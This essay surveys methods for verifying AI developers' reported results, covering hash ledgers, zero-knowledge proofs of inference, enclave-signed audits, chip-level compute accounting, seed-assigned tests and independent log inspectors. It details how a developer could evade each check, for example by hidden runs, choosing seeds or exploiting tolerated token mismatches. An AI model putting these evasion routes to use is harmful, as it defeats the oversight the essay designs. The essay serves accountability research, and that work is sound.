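At least one developer, Anthropic, published commitments to withheld results in 2026. The results are software vulnerabilities, which could help attackers if released too early. Anthropic keeps a public ledger with one hash for each vulnerability. The ledger shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic has told the software's maintainers, and Anthropic adds details as the finding moves towards disclosure. The model behind many of the findings, Claude Mythos Preview, is closed to most people. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) put the number of organisations with access at roughly 50 in April.

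The date is weaker evidence than the hash. It comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider who saved a copy of the ledger in June can be sure a finding listed in it existed by June, but has to take Anthropic's word for any earlier date.

A hash also doesn't show that the finding behind it is real. A developer could commit to two opposite predictions and later open only the one that came true. Readers can rule this out only if the developer eventually has to open every hash on the list.

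Anthropic (2026) also published counts of the model's findings, listing 23,019 candidates as of 22 May. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. If the firms reviewed a random sample, the share of valid findings among all the candidates is probably within about 1.3 percentage points of that figure. If somebody chose which ones to review, the share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 99.2%. The 90.8% measures how often the reviewed claims were correct. How often a search succeeds can't be calculated from these counts, because searches that turn up nothing produce no candidates.

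### Proving that the model produced an output

A developer's own mathematicians could write a proof, credit it to the model and commit to the file. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can rule this out. The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each output. This is a small file showing that a model whose weights have that hash produces that output from a given input. Anyone can check the file without seeing the weights, though it reveals the general type of model. If the developer also publishes the input, readers can see whether the prompt contained a hint.

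The hash of the weights would be useful even without the proofs. If OpenAI had published one for the internal version of Astra in August, an inspector could later have checked whether the released model was the same.

However, zero-knowledge proofs do not show how many times a developer ran the model. The developer can run it 1,000 times, prove that the one good output is genuine, and delete the other 999.

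The proofs are also slow to generate, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token needs its own proof. South and colleagues tested a language model with 250,000 parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and each proof took 2,781 seconds. Newer systems can handle much larger models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a proof for the 125,300 reasoning tokens in one of Huang's typical successful runs would take more than ten years, unless the developer spread the work over many machines.

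To save effort, South and colleagues suggest publishing outputs immediately and proving only those that somebody challenges. Another shortcut is to commit to the whole computation and then open randomly chosen parts of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that such a commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model with an earlier zero-knowledge system. Each of these lighter proofs is about 3.4 megabytes.

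### Logs signed by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that even the owner of the machine cannot read or alter. The hardware then signs a statement of what ran there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a model whose developer and auditor do not trust each other. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions and the scoring program. The enclave runs the test and produces a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the program, and this statement goes into a public log. Neither side sees the other's secrets, but both have to trust the company that made the hardware.

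The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for such models. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, so a run of 125,300 tokens would take about 19 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as fivefold on GPUs with built-in enclaves, but these did not yet support models that need several GPUs.

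Signed records can include failed runs. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, describe a program that monitors a researcher's experiments and registers each run with an outside service when it ends, even if the run failed or the researcher interrupted it. The final report gives the number of runs and how many the researcher kept. Keita and Homan acknowledge that the program misses any run the researcher carries out where it isn't monitoring.

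That gap closes if nobody can make an attempt outside the logged system. *STAR* (2019) applied this idea to statistics. The data stay encrypted, and researchers test their hypotheses through a system that certifies each test, so an auditor can later see everything they tried. A developer can't restrict access to its own model in the same way, because it could have kept another copy of the weights after training.

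Auditors can instead hide the questions from the developer. In the scheme of Schnabl and colleagues, the questions enter the enclave encrypted, and a developer that has never seen them cannot try them anywhere else. The signed log then covers every attempt at those questions. The log may miss attempts at problems the developer chose itself, which include everything in OpenAI's August and October releases.

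### Accounting for the computing

Outsiders could check for missing attempts on the developer's own problems by examining how it used its computers. Every run takes chip time, so if the declared work accounts for all the time available on all the developer's chips, no time was left for hidden runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how chips could issue receipts for their work, and how a company could prove that it had not done something by showing that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

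The receipts have to be almost complete. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and an attempt on a problem takes 24 chip-hours. If the receipts account for 99% of those chip-hours, the missing 1% is enough for 3,000 hidden attempts. To limit hidden attempts to 40, the receipts would have to account for about 99.987%.

Most proposals of this kind aim to detect something much larger. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to detect the secret training of large models. Each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the developer would have to explain where those weights came from. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check for tampering, and a register of chip sales would show how many chips each company owns.

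Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days. At a company with 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3's in 2020 would take about 24,300 samples a year, while catching one 400 times larger would take only 60. At 24 chip-hours each, 4,000 hidden attempts on mathematical problems would use only slightly more computing than the GPT-3 run, and a few dozen would be practically impossible to detect.

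A developer could also hide an attempt by declaring it as customer use, because a chip holds the same weights whether it is being used to prove a theorem or to answer a customer. A claim of customer use is less convincing for a closed model, which has no customers, though employees may use it for many other tasks.

Electricity use is an independent but rough measure of computing. A data centre's operator controls the chips' speed and number format, both of which affect how much computing it gets from the same power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also notes that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work took place. Inspectors can set a much tighter limit on hidden computing if they can repeat the declared work, according to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*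 (2025) suggests repeating a random sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust.

These checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about, so a developer could make attempts on rented machines and leave out the failures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find undeclared computing, including satellite images, inspections and protection for whistleblowers. For hidden attempts on mathematical problems, whistleblowers are probably the most useful, because a few thousand runs would not show up on a satellite image but several employees would know about them.

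Even an incomplete account would help, because a trustworthy figure for total computing use raises the minimum success rate that outsiders can calculate from the number of published successes.

### Checking an output against a seed

A language model's answers vary because the software picks tokens partly at random. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines all of the noise, so someone with the same weights, prompt and seed should get the same answer.

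In practice, small rounding differences between machines can change a token, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times with the random noise switched off and got 80 different answers. To avoid this problem, their verifier feeds the finished text through the model in a single pass instead of generating the answer again. It then checks which token the seed would have selected at each position, given the text so far. With honest outputs, more than 98% of the tokens match. For two models with 8 billion parameters, the method detects a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens.

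| Method | Size of model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (South and colleagues) | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per proof |
| Zero-knowledge proof (cited by Karvonen and colleagues) | 7 billion | About 2,646 seconds per token |
| Secure hardware (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
| Seed check (Karvonen and colleagues) | Up to 30 billion | One pass through the model for each text |

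The seed check takes by far the least computation for long proofs, but the verifier needs the weights. Karvonen and colleagues say that customers cannot use it on models whose weights are private. An inspector with the weights or a program in an enclave could.

Like the other proofs of origin, the check does not show how many attempts the developer made. A developer can try 1,000 seeds, report the one that worked, and still pass. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer chose the seed can establish only that the model could have produced the output. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the explanations that companies give for automated decisions.

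### One seed for each question

If the developer cannot choose the seed, its hidden runs become useless. A test could work as follows.

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and of everything else that affects the answer, including the standard prompt, the software and the limit on tokens.
2. Outsiders reveal the questions.
3. A public beacon publishes a random number, which fixes a separate seed for each question.
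4. The developer submits the answer that the model gives with that seed. A missing answer counts as a failure.
5. Someone with access to the weights checks a random sample of the answers against their seeds.

The developer may run the model with other seeds as often as it likes and may well find correct answers, but it cannot submit them. Its mathematicians cannot improve the submitted answer either, because the assigned seed determines it before anyone reads it. The share of correct answers therefore estimates the success rate per attempt, averaged over the questions. To measure the success rate per problem at 20 attempts each, outsiders would assign 20 seeds to every question.

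*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a public testing platform with some of the same features. Test writers commit to their tests in advance, and the platform gives each model every test only once.

The table shows how well the design resists cheating, assuming 100 questions and a model with a 10% chance of solving each one on each attempt.

| What the developer does | Average score out of 100 |
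|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 10 |
| Makes 50 hidden runs per question, with assigned seeds | 10 |
| Makes 50 hidden runs per question and chooses its own seeds | Over 99 |
| Enters ten versions of the model and reports only the best | Nearly 15 |
| Learns ten of the questions before committing and builds in the answers | 19 |

The most serious remaining weakness is that a developer might learn the questions early. If it learns a question before it commits to the weights, it can spend as long as it likes solving it, using people and unlimited computing, and then train the model to remember the answer. Learning the question after committing doesn't help. Outsiders can reduce the damage from a leak by preparing 1,000 questions and letting the beacon pick 100. If ten of the 1,000 leak, on average one of them appears in the test, and a model that would have scored 10 scores 10.9.

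A developer can also drop out. It learns the seeds at the same moment as everyone else, so it can work out its score before submitting anything and claim a technical fault if the score is bad. Requiring advance registration and scoring missing answers as zero prevents this, as in other outside tests, though these rules will occasionally penalise an honest developer for a real fault. The organisers also have to limit each developer to one entry, which prevents the trick with ten versions. The design does nothing about developers that never enter.

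Allowing inexact reproduction leaves a less obvious loophole. At some positions two tokens have nearly equal totals, and a dishonest developer could try both, since a verifier would accept either as the result of rounding. If the check tolerates mismatches in up to 2% of the tokens, a proof of 125,300 tokens can contain about 2,500 of them. Just ten such choices give 1,024 versions of the answer, all apparently consistent with the assigned seed, and ten odd tokens would be hard to notice. If each version behaved like a fresh attempt, the developer of a model that succeeds 1% of the time would almost certainly find a correct answer among them.

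The organisers can close this loophole by requiring exact reproduction. Karvonen and colleagues point to software that gives identical results on the same type of chip, and the developer could include both the software and the chip type in its commitment. The verifier would then accept only a perfect match. Alternatively, the model could run in an enclave that receives the seed directly from the beacon and signs the first answer it produces.

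Agents that use tools are harder to test in this way. A web search can return different pages an hour later, and when many agents work together, the result may depend on which one finishes first. The organisers would have to switch off web access and record everything the tools return. A single model that writes a proof from one prompt, as OpenAI described for most of its October results, is much easier to test this way than the 10,000 agents behind its Navier–Stokes solution.

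A developer could also apply the design to its own problems by committing to a list of 4,000 and using public seeds. This would show that only one attempt at each problem counted, but not how the developer chose the problems, since it could have used hidden runs beforehand to find the ones the model usually solves.

### An inspector who reads the logs

Assigned seeds can't help with results that a developer has already published. Somebody would have to read OpenAI's records to find out how many problems the company tried in August. An independent inspector could read them privately and publish only the rates.

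The log an inspector sees may still be missing entries, but the inspector has more ways to notice them than an outsider with a list of hashes. The inspector can compare the log with the computing system's records, which attribute each run to a team or project, and ask employees whether they remember experiments that the log leaves out. If the run numbers jump from 812 to 1,377, the inspector can ask what happened to the runs in between. To hide runs, a developer would have to falsify several sets of records and rely on everyone involved to stay silent.

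An inspector can learn about past attempts only from logs. With permission to query the model, an inspector can measure its hit rate on new questions. With the weights, an inspector can check that recorded outputs came from the model.

| Method | Access to logs | Access to queries | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of committed outputs | Only the outputs in the random sample | None | None |
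| Zero-knowledge proof | None | None | Only a hash |
| Secure hardware | The signed statements | The auditor supplies the questions | None, because they stay encrypted |
| Computing accounts | Records of all work on all chips | None | Needed to repeat declared work |
| Assigned seeds | The submitted answers | Outsiders supply the questions | Needed for the seed check, unless an enclave replaces it |
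| Inspector counting past attempts | The full log | Optional | Optional |

The logs matter more than the weights for checking the hit rate. Most developers would also find it easier to show their logs to a trusted inspector than to hand over the weights, which are far more valuable to a thief.

A company can still disclose selectively if it pays the inspector, chooses which model to inspect and can block the report, because the inspector is then not independent. It could commission five inspections and publish only the most flattering. The two sides should therefore announce the inspection before it starts and agree that the inspector will publish the result whatever it is. Independent funding is harder to arrange. The members of AGMAI take no money from AI companies, but reading thousands of log entries is a full-time job, so the money might have to come from a public body or a fund to which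 all developers contribute. Having two inspectors count separately would offer some protection against error and collusion.

Publishing only success rates protects most secrets. But if an inspector reports a separate rate for each field of mathematics and the developer tried only one problem in some field, readers will learn whether the model solved it. The inspector can avoid this by combining fields with few problems.

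Hazardous outputs need stricter rules. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, studied how AI-designed proteins affect the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion report, describes these companies as a key choke point because they turn digital designs into physical material. Publishing all the study's data could have helped someone get a dangerous order past the checks, so the researchers withheld the sensitive material from the open publication and offered access to it in tiers, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous parts.

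A developer of a closed biological model could organise its records in the same way. Everyone would see the number of designs and the share that worked. Approved scientists could also see which kinds of protein the model had tried to design, and only a few vetted inspectors would read the designs. The inspectors could confirm that the log contains 500 designs and that the developer's reported outcomes match the laboratory's notes. But they could not repeat the experiments on the most dangerous designs without making the proteins, so the success rate for those designs would depend on the developer's measurements.
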